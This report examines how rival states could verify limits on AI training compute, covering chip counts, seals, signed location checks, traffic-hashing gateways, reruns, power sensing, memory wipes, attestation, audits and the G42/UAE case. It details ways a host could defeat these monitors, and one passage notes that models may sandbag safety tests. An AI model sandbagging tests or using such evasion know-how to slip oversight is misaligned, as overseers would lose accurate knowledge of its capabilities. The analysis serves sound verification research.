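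A count shows only which chips were present on the day of the inspection. If the host could move chips and use them between routine visits, Scher and Thiergart recommend continuous monitoring, with cameras on the chips and joint control of the perimeter and the gates. They take the idea of monitoring the gates from START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which let each side monitor what came out of certain plants on the other side. The precedent shows that rivals can accept foreign inspectors at a sensitive site for years. But chips are easier to sneak out than missiles, because a missile needs a railway wagon or a large truck, while one person can carry a chip module. Inspectors at a data centre would have to check people and hand luggage as well as vehicles.

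Seals reduce the work of the next visit. An inspector closes a server or storage cage with a numbered seal that nobody can open and restore without leaving traces, then photographs it. If the seal is intact a month later, the chips inside are presumably the ones the inspector counted. The host can still open the case, however, and has all month to practise on copies of the seal. Seals therefore need features that are hard to reproduce, and inspectors should take some back to their own laboratory for examination.

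Cameras have a similar weakness, because the host supplies their electricity and controls what stands in front of them. The inspectors would install their own cameras, which would have batteries and sign each image as it is recorded. Some interruptions will still occur, so the parties can agree that any gap in the recording leads to a new count of the chips in that hall, whatever the cause. The relying party then doesn't have to prove that a power cut was deliberate, and the host gains little from arranging one.

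The best way for a host to hide diversion is to report healthy chips as broken. If 2% of a fleet of 100,000 fails each year, 2,000 chips leave their racks legitimately, twice the 1,000-chip diversion that inspectors are looking for. A host could report 1,000 healthy chips as failures, and the register would still balance. To prevent this, the host would log each failure with the serial number and date, and keep the chip in a sealed store until an inspector has read its number and watched it being destroyed. If the chip goes back to the maker instead, the maker's receipt closes the entry. Replacements come in through the monitored gate, and the host adds them to the register before installing them.

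The same log records new deliveries and transfers. The 14 days' notice in the draft treaty gives inspectors at both ends time to prepare. They can check the serial numbers on departure and arrival, and the travel time between the two sites limits how long the chips can be out of sight.

All of this is easier with fewer sites, so Scher and Thiergart suggest moving the chips into a few data centres while companies and individuals keep ownership of them. The drawback is that the host's rivals learn where nearly all of its computing power is.

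### Asking the chip where it is

Remote checks estimate a chip's distance from the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that returns within 5 milliseconds came from no more than 500 km away, or 750 km if the host has a link that carries signals at the full speed of light. The host can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but it can't make the reply arrive early. Using several servers in different places narrows down the area.

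Scher and Thiergart call locating chips by network delay relatively imprecise, which matters much more to some relying parties than to others. A supplier that fears smuggling wants to know whether a chip sold to Abu Dhabi is now in Shanghai, about 6,000 km away, and a reply within 5 milliseconds rules that out. A relying party under a compute limit instead worries that the host has moved chips from a declared hall to a hidden one in the same country. Moving a chip 30 km adds 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip, which ordinary variation in network delay can hide. A host as large as China or the United States has a lot of room to move chips without changing the result.

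The low precision also has a benefit. Remote checks reveal only a chip's general location and don't require the host to let foreigners into the building, so the host may agree to them even if it would refuse inspectors.

The method depends on the private key staying secret. If the host extracts a chip's key, it can put the key in a cheap device at the declared site and use the chip elsewhere, and the replies will still look genuine. The H100 already has such a key, but the two authors doubt that it is secure against a capable state. MIRI, summarising their work in 2026, still said that current chip security was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting keys. If every chip has its own key, the host must extract one for each chip it wants to hide, though a technique that has worked once will probably work again. A disconnected chip sends no reply, and the relying party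 can't tell whether it is hidden or broken without visiting the site.

A sturdier version puts the chip and a small secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Each side would also have to make sure that the other had not built in a secret way to extract the key. Fitting the enclosure requires physical access to every chip, so for chips already in use the remote method still begins with an inspection.

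| Method | What it can show | What it assumes about a host that owns the building |
|---|---|---|
| Physical count | The sampled chips were in their places that day | It lets inspectors in and can't fill gaps during the count |
| Seals, cameras and monitored gates | Nobody has moved a chip since the count | It can't forge a seal, deceive a camera or get a chip past the gate |
| Signed replies from present chips | The chip, or a device that has its key, is within some hundreds of kilometres of a server | It can't extract a key from a chip in its own possession |
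| Signed replies from enclosed chips | The chip itself is in that area | It can't open the enclosure without destroying the chip |

Until the enclosures exist, inspectors have to do most of the checking. The signed replies are still useful because a host that wanted to hide chips would have to defeat both the replies and the count.

### How the United States watches its chips in the UAE

The only live case found of a supplier monitoring chips on foreign soil involves G42, the UAE's leading AI company, which runs the monitoring itself. In late 2024, G42's chair was also the country's national security adviser (CSIS, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*), so the system's operator is hard to separate from the host government. The monitoring is an export control measure, meant to keep US chips and their computing power away from China and other barred users, and involves no limit on training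 compute.

G42 describes two systems. The first, the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), is a set of security rules for the places where the US chips run. G42 lists controls on physical and digital access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of regulated equipment from the rest. The company says it developed the RTE under the guidance of both governments and in line with the principles of a US government catalogue of security controls. The Star's *US opens advanced chip gateway to G42* (2025) reported that the US Commerce Department had approved the RTE.

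The Common Operating Picture (COP) is meant to be the part outsiders can see. G42 announced its "intent" to build a system that would continuously show the location, control and authorised use of US chips. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track computing use down to the individual token, the unit of text a language model processes.

It is hard to tell how much of the COP exists. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release, says the US licences build on "a common operating picture", but the phrase may mean only a shared understanding. In its account of a meeting on 26 March 2026, the State Department said the RTE was already operational, while G42 and its US partners were "exploring" a COP, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

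The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, a web page that promotes the relationship, gives the most confident account. It says that G42 is piloting the COP and that the COP tracks every token and workload and gives US partners "real-time, verifiable visibility". The page mentions events of July 2026, so the project may have advanced since March. But the embassy has a strong incentive to describe a plan as a working system, because the UAE wants more chips. On the same page, Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, says more cautiously that G42 "agreed to build" a system that "could" give American policymakers total transparency, and he calls it voluntary.

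It is also unclear who would look at the data. "US partners" might mean government officials, or companies such as Microsoft that work with G42. G42 promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could be anything from a live feed to a quarterly meeting. In its description of the RTE, G42 doesn't name anyone outside the company who reads the logs.

No independent test of either system appears to be public, and the nearest thing to one is the CSIS visit. The scholars toured a data centre run by G42 and Microsoft, whose representatives told them that its security matched normal US commercial standards. The scholars found no evidence to dispute this, and they also asked whether commercial standards would be enough against a state. The UAE embassy had arranged some of the meetings, and a tour can't establish whether 1,000 chips are missing. The visit took place before G42 announced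 the COP.

US law does not make up for this. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a US rule issued in July, lets G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. The US keeps an Export Control Officer in the country who works with the local authorities, but the rule mentions neither the RTE nor the COP. Unless an unpublished agreement requires the systems, G42 could apparently stop using them without breaking the rule. The November remote-access rule left this arrangement largely in place. It keeps the licence requirement for the UAE with an exception for pre-approved entities, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

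Neither G42 nor the embassy mentions steps that make a count hard to fake, such as samples chosen by outsiders, or seals and cameras that the US controls. In both accounts, the data come from equipment in the host's possession. Such data may satisfy a supplier that can stop deliveries if it becomes suspicious, but they would give a rival only weak evidence.

The United States could test the COP with little effort. Officials could draw a random sample of serial numbers from the makers' shipping records, go to the site and compare what they find with what the COP shows. Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI, could power several hundred thousand chips. Checking about 1,500 of them at random would probably reveal a shortfall of 1,000. Officials could also have a few servers moved without telling the people who run the COP, and see how long it takes to show the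 change.

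## Checking what the declared chips are doing

An inspector can't tell from a chip's serial number whether the chip is serving customers or training a forbidden model. The inspector could find out by reading the host's code, data and weights, but no state would let a rival do that. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of a computing job that an outsider can check without learning what the job contains.

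*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the US think tank RAND, divides verification at declared sites into three parts. The relying party has to establish that the declared workloads ran as the host described them, that the models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, and that the chips did nothing else.

### Recording the traffic

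A forbidden model is worth much less to the host if neither its weights nor its answers can leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and four colleagues, builds on this idea by proposing a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world.

1. Two devices, one from each side, combine sealed random numbers, as the host and the inspectors do when they draw the chips for a count.
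2. The gateway uses these random values to overwrite the parts of each data packet where the host could hide a message. It also sends packets out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message.
3. A processor computes hashes of the packets' content and passes only the hashes to the relying party.
4. Optical splitters, which are passive pieces of glass fibre, give each side a copy of what the other side's devices send. The host can confirm that nothing but hashes goes out, and the relying party can confirm that the host has not altered them.
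5. The host stores the full content. The relying party later picks some hashes at random, and the host delivers the matching content to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared workloads without showing it to the relying party.

If a host misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic there is. The sampling logic is the same as in a chip count.

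Each side brings its own devices and watches the other's through the splitters, so the design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Rivals would struggle to agree on one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey's conclusion that no single technique gives enough assurance that a capable state hasn't tampered with a chip's design or manufacture.

Nobody has built the gateway yet, so its cost is unknown. The five researchers expect that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Single servers at Google already process 37 gigabits per second in a related task, so the speed is probably achievable, but the design still needs tests on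 real hardware and attempts by specialists to defeat it.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A language model picks its words partly at random, and a rerun doesn't reproduce them perfectly, so the host has some room to hide data in the choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the host controls every answer. A host that sent data by faking hardware failures could leak only about one kilobit a day.

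The gateway makes the result of a forbidden run hard to extract but doesn't detect the run itself, so the host would already be in breach by the time the relying party noticed anything. It also works only if the monitored cables are the only way for data to leave. Because the host controls the building, it could bypass the gateway with a radio link or a technician carrying a drive. The gate searches and cameras that protect a chip count are therefore necessary here too.

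### Running a sample again

Recomputation tests whether a declared job happened as the host described it. During a training run, the host saves checkpoints at agreed intervals and gives the relying party a hash of each. The relying party then randomly picks a stretch between two checkpoints. The host hands the opening checkpoint, the data and the code to a trusted cluster, which repeats that part of the training and compares the result with the closing checkpoint. To check inference, the cluster reruns a sample of requests and compares the answers.

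Suppose a host declares a run of 10^24 FLOP and saves 1,000 checkpoints, so that each stretch between checkpoints takes 10^21 FLOP. If the host has misdescribed a tenth of the stretches, 30 random reruns have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, and 1,000 H100s could finish the reruns within a day. If it has misdescribed only 1%, a 95% chance requires about 260 reruns, or a quarter of the original run. Saving more checkpoints makes each stretch shorter and reduces the compute needed for checking. With 100,000 checkpoints, 300 reruns would give the same 95% chance and repeat only 0.3% of the run.

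The drawback is the storage that checkpoints need. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the verification start-up Lucid Computing, uses 8 bytes per parameter as a low estimate of what a training run must hold in memory. On that estimate, each checkpoint of a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 0.8 terabytes, and 100,000 checkpoints take up 80 petabytes. The parties would have to decide how much storage the host should pay for.

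Rerunning a computation often fails to reproduce the output exactly, even when the host is honest. Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can change between runs, so the last digits differ and occasionally the model picks another word. If the relying party tolerates small differences, the host can use them to hide data, as described above. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference already repeats exactly when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek published software in 2026 that makes a large commercial model repeatable. The host would have to log the hardware, software and grouping used.

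Both sides would have to build or inspect the trusted cluster, because whoever controlled it alone could fake a match or steal the model. The cluster processes the model's weights, the training data and possibly customers' messages, but the relying party should learn only whether the results agree. The host could also try to write code and data that pass a partial rerun but misrepresent the whole job. Baker and colleagues list tests to catch this among the unsolved problems.

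### Restricting the traffic instead

A brief from Lucid Computing proposes a way to avoid recomputation. The host would divide its inference chips into groups, called pods, each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. Network equipment would cap each pod's external traffic at a rate ample for answering users but far too low for the constant communication between chips in a large training run. A router would send each request to a random pod, so that pods could not easily cooperate. In the brief's example, a pod is one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips with a cap of one gigabit per second.

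Lucid calculates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times the estimated size of today's largest, would need at least 350 times as many chips or take 350 times as long under these restrictions. This is partly because the training state would fill the memory of about 36 racks. The relying party never needs the weights or the messages, and both sides can inspect the ordinary network equipment or install their own in series. However, the host's pods could no longer run tools, browse the web or fine-tune models.

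The figure of 350 comes from an analysis that Lucid generated with an AI research tool. When Lucid published the design, it had not built the system or let anyone attack it. The brief also acknowledges that the guarantee is weaker for models below the current frontier. At the speed Lucid assumes, one rack could perform 10^24 operations in about 40 days without exchanging data with another rack, but it would need about 11 years to reach 10^26. Traffic caps could therefore support a limit around 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, but not the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

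### Reading the power supply

The current a chip draws varies with its workload, and a sensor on the power cable can record it without touching the chip's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a current-sensing coil onto the supply of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings per second. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it was not trained on. Training was identifiable mainly by the current drawn when the chip updates the model's parameters.

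This is a good result from a small test of about 78 minutes of recordings on one chip. At a 3% error rate, a relying party that checked one five-second recording per hour from each of 100,000 chips would misclassify about 72,000 recordings a day. Repeated readings would average out random errors but not errors caused by how a host wrote its program. Gargiulo and Kulp also consider an operator who reshapes the training program to avoid recognition, which a state host would have strong reason to do.

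Another approach compares each recording with a reference for the job the host has declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers tests of this check with a complete reference and with an incomplete or corrupt one. If the host makes the reference, it can record the forbidden job instead of the declared one, so the signals will match and the check will raise no alarm. The relying party should therefore make the reference itself by running the declared code on a chip it has inspected. How often false alarms occur and whether a reference stays valid over time are open questions.

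Power readings can help with the harder task of checking whether the log is complete. A hall of 100,000 H100s draws up to 70 megawatts at full load. If the declared jobs account for 63 megawatts and the meters show 70, the other 7 could be powering 10,000 chips doing undeclared work. Even an estimate accurate to 1% leaves 0.7 megawatts unexplained, enough for about 1,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The host can also understate how efficiently a declared job uses the chips and run other work on the spare capacity. Baker and colleagues therefore want better models of how efficiently each job should run and how much power it should take.

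The relying party can build the power sensors, but they would be attached to the host's wiring, where the host could add dummy loads or a second supply. Their readings show when the chips are busy and perhaps what kind of model the chips are running. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that better AI analysis will help inspectors detect violations but also infer unrelated secrets from the same data. A host that accepts a detailed power recording today can't know what a rival will be able to extract from it in five years. It would be safer to process the recordings inside a sealed device and release only the workload's classification.

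### Erasing the memory

A training run has to keep its parameters and some additional numbers from one step to the next. For a model with a trillion parameters, these take up 8 to 16 terabytes under the range of assumptions in Lucid's brief. If the relying party can have everything stored on the machines erased at times the host can't predict, a hidden run has to start again or store these numbers somewhere else.

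To check that a machine has erased its memory, the relying party sends it enough random data to fill the memory. It then sends a new random number and asks for a hash of that number combined with all the data. A machine that has kept part of a model has no room for all the random data and can't compute the right answer. The deadline has to be short enough that the machine can't fetch the missing data from elsewhere. Over a 100-gigabit link, filling the 13.5 terabytes of fast memory in the rack described above would take about 18 minutes, during which the rack could not serve users.

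The relying party can check a memory wipe without access to the host's files, and it learns little more than the size of the memory. The check also needs no special chip, because the host's own machines store the data and compute the hash. It can fail if the host has storage that the relying party doesn't know about, such as an extra drive in a server, so inspectors have to open the machines first. The gateway also has to stop the host from sending the training state out and bringing it back. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is developing memory wipes, among other components.

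### Asking the chip what it ran

In attestation, a machine's hardware measures the software it loads at startup, and the chip signs a statement of those measurements with its private key. The relying party compares the statement with a list of approved software. If the approved software also logs which model it loads and whether it is training, the relying party can trust the log without seeing the model.

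Lucid Computing is building software of this kind, which runs in a part of the chip that other programs can't read or alter. *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (Free Times, 2026) reports that the software can confirm that a particular model is running, or that the chip is training, and sends out only a yes or a no, which reveals little else about the chip's work.

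Checks that use a processor's built-in security features depend on trusting the chip maker. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells software for confidential computing, announced a common format in August for recording which software and policies governed an AI system. The format relies on security features that companies such as AMD build into their processors. A business customer may trust AMD, but a Chinese ministry would have to trust an American company's keys and designs. The US government would have the same problem with Chinese-made chips. Free Times traces some of China's scepticism to a 2025 dispute over Nvidia, after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

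The host also holds the chip, and if it extracts the key, it can sign false statements about workloads as easily as about location. Baker and colleagues consider on-chip features potentially the most precise kind of evidence but warn that the parties might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

### Records of how the host used its compute

The methods above need a declaration to check. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors have to check that the compute they can see is used as reported and that the company isn't secretly using other compute. Lifland wants all compute tracked because a company can evade almost any rule, including one about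 safeguards, by doing the forbidden thing on machines that nobody monitors.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) describes a procedure in which a company logs every job with its owner, the type of chip, the time, the model, and the code or data. The company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, and the company estimates how much of its capacity was idle. Every two weeks it publishes the share of compute in each category, the conversion ratios, the likely errors, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from those classed as not making AI more capable. An outside auditor checks the result.

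In one example of a company under no restrictions, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, serving customers takes 19%, and serving customers in ways that feed back into training takes another 2%. A slowdown might reduce the share for capabilities research to 20%. The public sees the shares, notes on method and error, and short project descriptions, but not the underlying records. The auditor sees code, datasets and many customer conversations, so the choice of auditor matters.

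Dean and Larsen's proposal covers companies, and much of its protection against lying comes from making disclosures carry legal liability, for example as part of a company's financial reports. They still expect some risk from dishonest executives and from conspiracies hidden from the leadership. When the host is a state, its employees write the logs and its courts decide whether to punish a false one. A foreign relying party could not count on the host's law, so it would have to test the records against power readings, traffic hashes and reruns.

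### What an error of 6% allows

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional audit measures could hold the error to about 6%, "even under significant adversarial pressure". This is an estimate, not the result of a trial audit, and they don't define what the 6% is a share of where they state it. Since the disclosures divide up a company's total compute, the most natural reading is that 6% of the total could be in the wrong category or missing from the log.

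Apply this to a host with a million H100-equivalents. The error covers 60,000 of them. At the speed assumed for the breakout times, 40% of peak, each performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day. That assumption is reasonable, since Meta reported 38–43% for its Llama 3 405B model, according to Lucid Computing. Together the 60,000 chips perform

60,000 × 3.5 × 10^19 ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP per day

and reach 10^25 FLOP in about five days. The run could start and finish between two of the fortnightly disclosures. The table repeats the calculation for other limits and shows how small the error would have to be to leave the relying party 29 days.

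| Limit on a training run | Time for 60,000 chips to reach it | Error that would leave 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 hours | 0.1% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5 days | 1% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 48 days | 10% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16 months | any |

An audit with a 6% error is therefore adequate for the two higher limits if the host has no hidden chips, but useless by itself for the two lower ones. The result also depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it applied only to the compute reported as capabilities research, and that were 20% of the total, the error would cover 12,000 chips, which would need about 24 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

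The five-day figure holds only if the host can gather the whole error into a single run. Ordinary mistakes would be thousands of small jobs in the wrong category, which nobody could use to train a large model. But a host planning a breach would deliberately concentrate the error, so the relying party has to plan for that case.

Dean and Larsen designed the audit to verify a slowdown in capabilities research. It suits that purpose much better than enforcing a ban on training runs above a threshold. If a company reports that it has cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, and the true figure is 26%, it has still made a deep cut. But an error of six percentage points can be large enough to hide a banned run. The parties would therefore need to check large jobs more precisely than the general allocation, for instance by requiring reruns and continuous power readings wherever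 more than 1,000 chips work together.

### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues group the available checks into six layers. They consider the layers largely independent and argue that any one of them could verify compliance if the parties implemented it fully.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; old chips may need replacing |
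| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters estimate total use, and trusted machines rerun declared jobs | Needs separate trusted clusters and better models of workloads |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a narrow, confidential channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
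| Interviews | Interviewers look for contradictions between staff accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Adversarial and hard to prove to others |

The parties could begin with the three layers that depend on people, which need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined host could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. They also limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for several months, so it does not cover smaller runs, such as 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips for one month.

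The layers of verification may be less independent when the host state controls the site. It employs the electricians, guards and network engineers, so if it has learned to bypass one device, it probably has the staff and access to bypass the next. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are valuable partly because they don't depend on the equipment in the building, although a state can frighten its own staff out of speaking up.

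Ben Harack, Robert Trager and their co-authors in the Oxford Martin School report propose that the parties install devices used only for verification in the host's data centres. The parties would also create a separate, shared data centre that both sides have inspected down to its hardware and code. The devices would record evidence of what the host's chips are doing. The sensitive material behind that evidence would be examined in the shared data centre, and only the answer to an agreed question would leave it. This design provides the secure facility that traffic hashes and reruns both require.

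The report is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties cover even those uses. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today, and they allow five years of work to change that. They leave open whether the parties would put the shared data centre in a neutral country or on the host's soil. The host would have to send its most valuable models there, so it would probably want its own guards at the door. IFP, a US think tank, has recommended that American agencies coordinate efforts to build a fully verifiable data centre, which could be a first example.

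Two pilots are testing parts of these designs. Amodo is assembling a rack of Nvidia H200s with network taps and DiFR, a technique that checks a model's answers while allowing for rounding differences. Lucid Computing runs a testbed with H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers decides what to test there and publishes the results, including failures, which is more informative than a demonstration by the maker. Amodo's account of both projects, written after July 2026, describes work in progress and gives no detection rates. Both pilots use racks rather than whole facilities, and neither involves a host state that wants to cheat.

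The field has grown quickly. In May, the *AViD Workshop 2026* brought together more than 100 researchers to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concluded in his overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026) that the tools were not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training now, he expects they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be turned back on.

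### Whether the tested model is the one in use

The host claims that each safety test result applies to the version it releases. To make this checkable, the host hashes the exact weights before the test and gives the hash to the relying party. Testers work only with the model that matches the hash. After the release, the relying party picks answers from the live model at random, and the trusted cluster reruns the requests that produced them on the tested weights. If the answers don't match, the host has to explain why. Any further training changes the hash, so the agreement has to specify which later changes require a new test.

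Cryptography may eventually replace the trusted cluster for this purpose. In November, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a specific model produced a specific answer. The provider first commits to its weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). It can then generate a proof of about 19 megabytes for each answer. Anyone with the commitment can check a proof in about 17 seconds on ordinary processors, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker's key.

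Producing the proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing as normal operation. A host could still do this for a sample of requests, since proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to its computing. The relying party would have to choose each request after the host has answered it. Otherwise, the host could use the tested model only for the answers it must prove.

A more serious obstacle is that FlashProve works with a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while commercial services normally use decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary answers with the whole-number model, and none matched its top choice at every word. The host would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check that proves less. The mathematical guarantees also don't automatically cover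 the fast checking program, and the developers describe the software as an unmaintained research project.

Even if the weights match perfectly, the model can behave differently for users, because the host can change its instructions, tools or filters without changing the weights. The claim being checked should therefore name the instructions and safeguards as well as the model, and the host should log every change to them.

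Checking that the tests ran as declared requires secrecy on both sides. A host that sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass, and testers who see the weights can copy them. The parties could run the test in the shared data centre, where both have inspected the program but neither sees the other's secret material. Harack and colleagues recommend this use of open infrastructure with secret test content. Before the test, the parties would agree on the pass mark, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. The site would log every attempt, since a host that can repeat a test privately will report only its best result.

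These checks don't detect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. Harack and colleagues list it among the open problems. A rerun would reproduce the low score because it would use the same weights and questions. The relying party would learn that the host had reported the test honestly, but it could still be wrong about what the model can do.

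## Looking for facilities the host has not declared

The checks described so far cover only chips that the host has declared. Suppose a host declares 100,000 chips, and inspectors confirm that each one is in its rack doing permitted work. If the host also keeps 10,000 chips in an undeclared building, it can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP there in about three days. The declared sites would make this easier, because they employ people who can run a large cluster and they give the host an innocent reason to import spare parts.

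How thorough the search must be depends on the limit. If the relying party wants any hidden fleet to need at least a year to reach the limit, the largest fleet the search can be allowed to miss is the limit divided by the work one chip does in a year, at the 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day assumed earlier. The last column assumes about one kilowatt per chip, as Koopmanschap and Barten do.

| Limit on a training run | Largest hidden fleet that would need a year | Power it would draw |
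|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 chips | 80 kW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 chips | 0.8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 chips | 8 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 chips | 80 MW |

The facilities the relying party is looking for range from sites that use as much electricity as a small town, at the top of the table, to a few racks in the back of a warehouse, at the bottom.

A verifier can count the chips that factories have made and trace them to their owners, since any it can't account for may be in undeclared facilities, or it can look for the buildings themselves. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracing chips. They cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, so a search for data centres would turn up mostly irrelevant sites, including some that run a government's classified networks. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if the parties tracked every new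 chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement took effect, because no new chips could reach such sites afterwards.

### Following chips from the factory

Chip accounting starts with an estimate of how many chips exist. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates this from chip makers' earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' figures. It also estimates how much advanced memory, logic and packaging the leading chip designers use, which gives a second check on output, since a company can't assemble more chips than its memory supply allows. The next steps are to assign the chips to buyers and find the sites where the buyers installed them. The relying party then compares the result for the host's territory with the host's register.

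Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to see how much of this can be done without any government's help. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to a named company. It had identified the facilities that housed about 3 million, or 15%. The second figure is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources.

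These "chips" are H100-equivalents, the unit in which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google's 5 million, a quarter of the world total. The count runs to the end of 2025. About 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner went to Chinese buyers, whom Epoch AI counts as one group. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, research laboratories and unknown buyers.

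Knowing who owns chips doesn't establish where they are, because a buyer may install them in another country or pass them on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has established what happened to the other 50,000, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted. The ownership data would still show a known buyer for all 136,000.

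Customs records can expose smuggled chips if the relying party compares both ends of a trade route. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an example from September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The method needed no inspectors, but it relied on China publishing honest import figures. A host that knew a rival was using the figures this way could stop publishing them.

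No newer edition of the 78% and 15% figures was found, but there are newer counts of where chips go. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. The earlier count put Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. It left out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 3% of the world total. That may explain part of the difference, although the two estimates also use different methods.

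New computing capacity now doubles every nine months. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of the total stock at the end of 2025. If the share of chips without a known owner stayed the same, their number would grow with the total, but a forbidden training run would not need more chips than before.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

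A host can't hide more chips than it could have obtained. The bound is therefore

hidden chips ≤ official purchases + smuggled chips + home production − declared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten apply a rough version of this to the whole world. They start with the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, judge that analysts could trace many of them, and estimate that "on the order of a million" would remain unaccounted for. At the assumed speed, a million chips in one cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes and 10^27 in 29 days. This bound is too loose to protect any of the limits in the draft agreements.

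The calculation for a single host is more useful. At the end of 2025, China's official purchases and domestic production together came to 1.12 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total could be between 1.41 million and 2.72 million. If China declared 1.41 million H100-equivalents, it might be telling the whole truth or hiding up to 1.3 million. At the median smuggling estimate, it would be hiding 370,000.

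The bound can be no tighter than the estimate of smuggling, which rests on a guess about what share of smuggling comes to light. Allegations from indictments and investigative reporting add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI assumed a median share of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their orders, gives a similar median total. This offers some support for the middle of the range but little for its ends.

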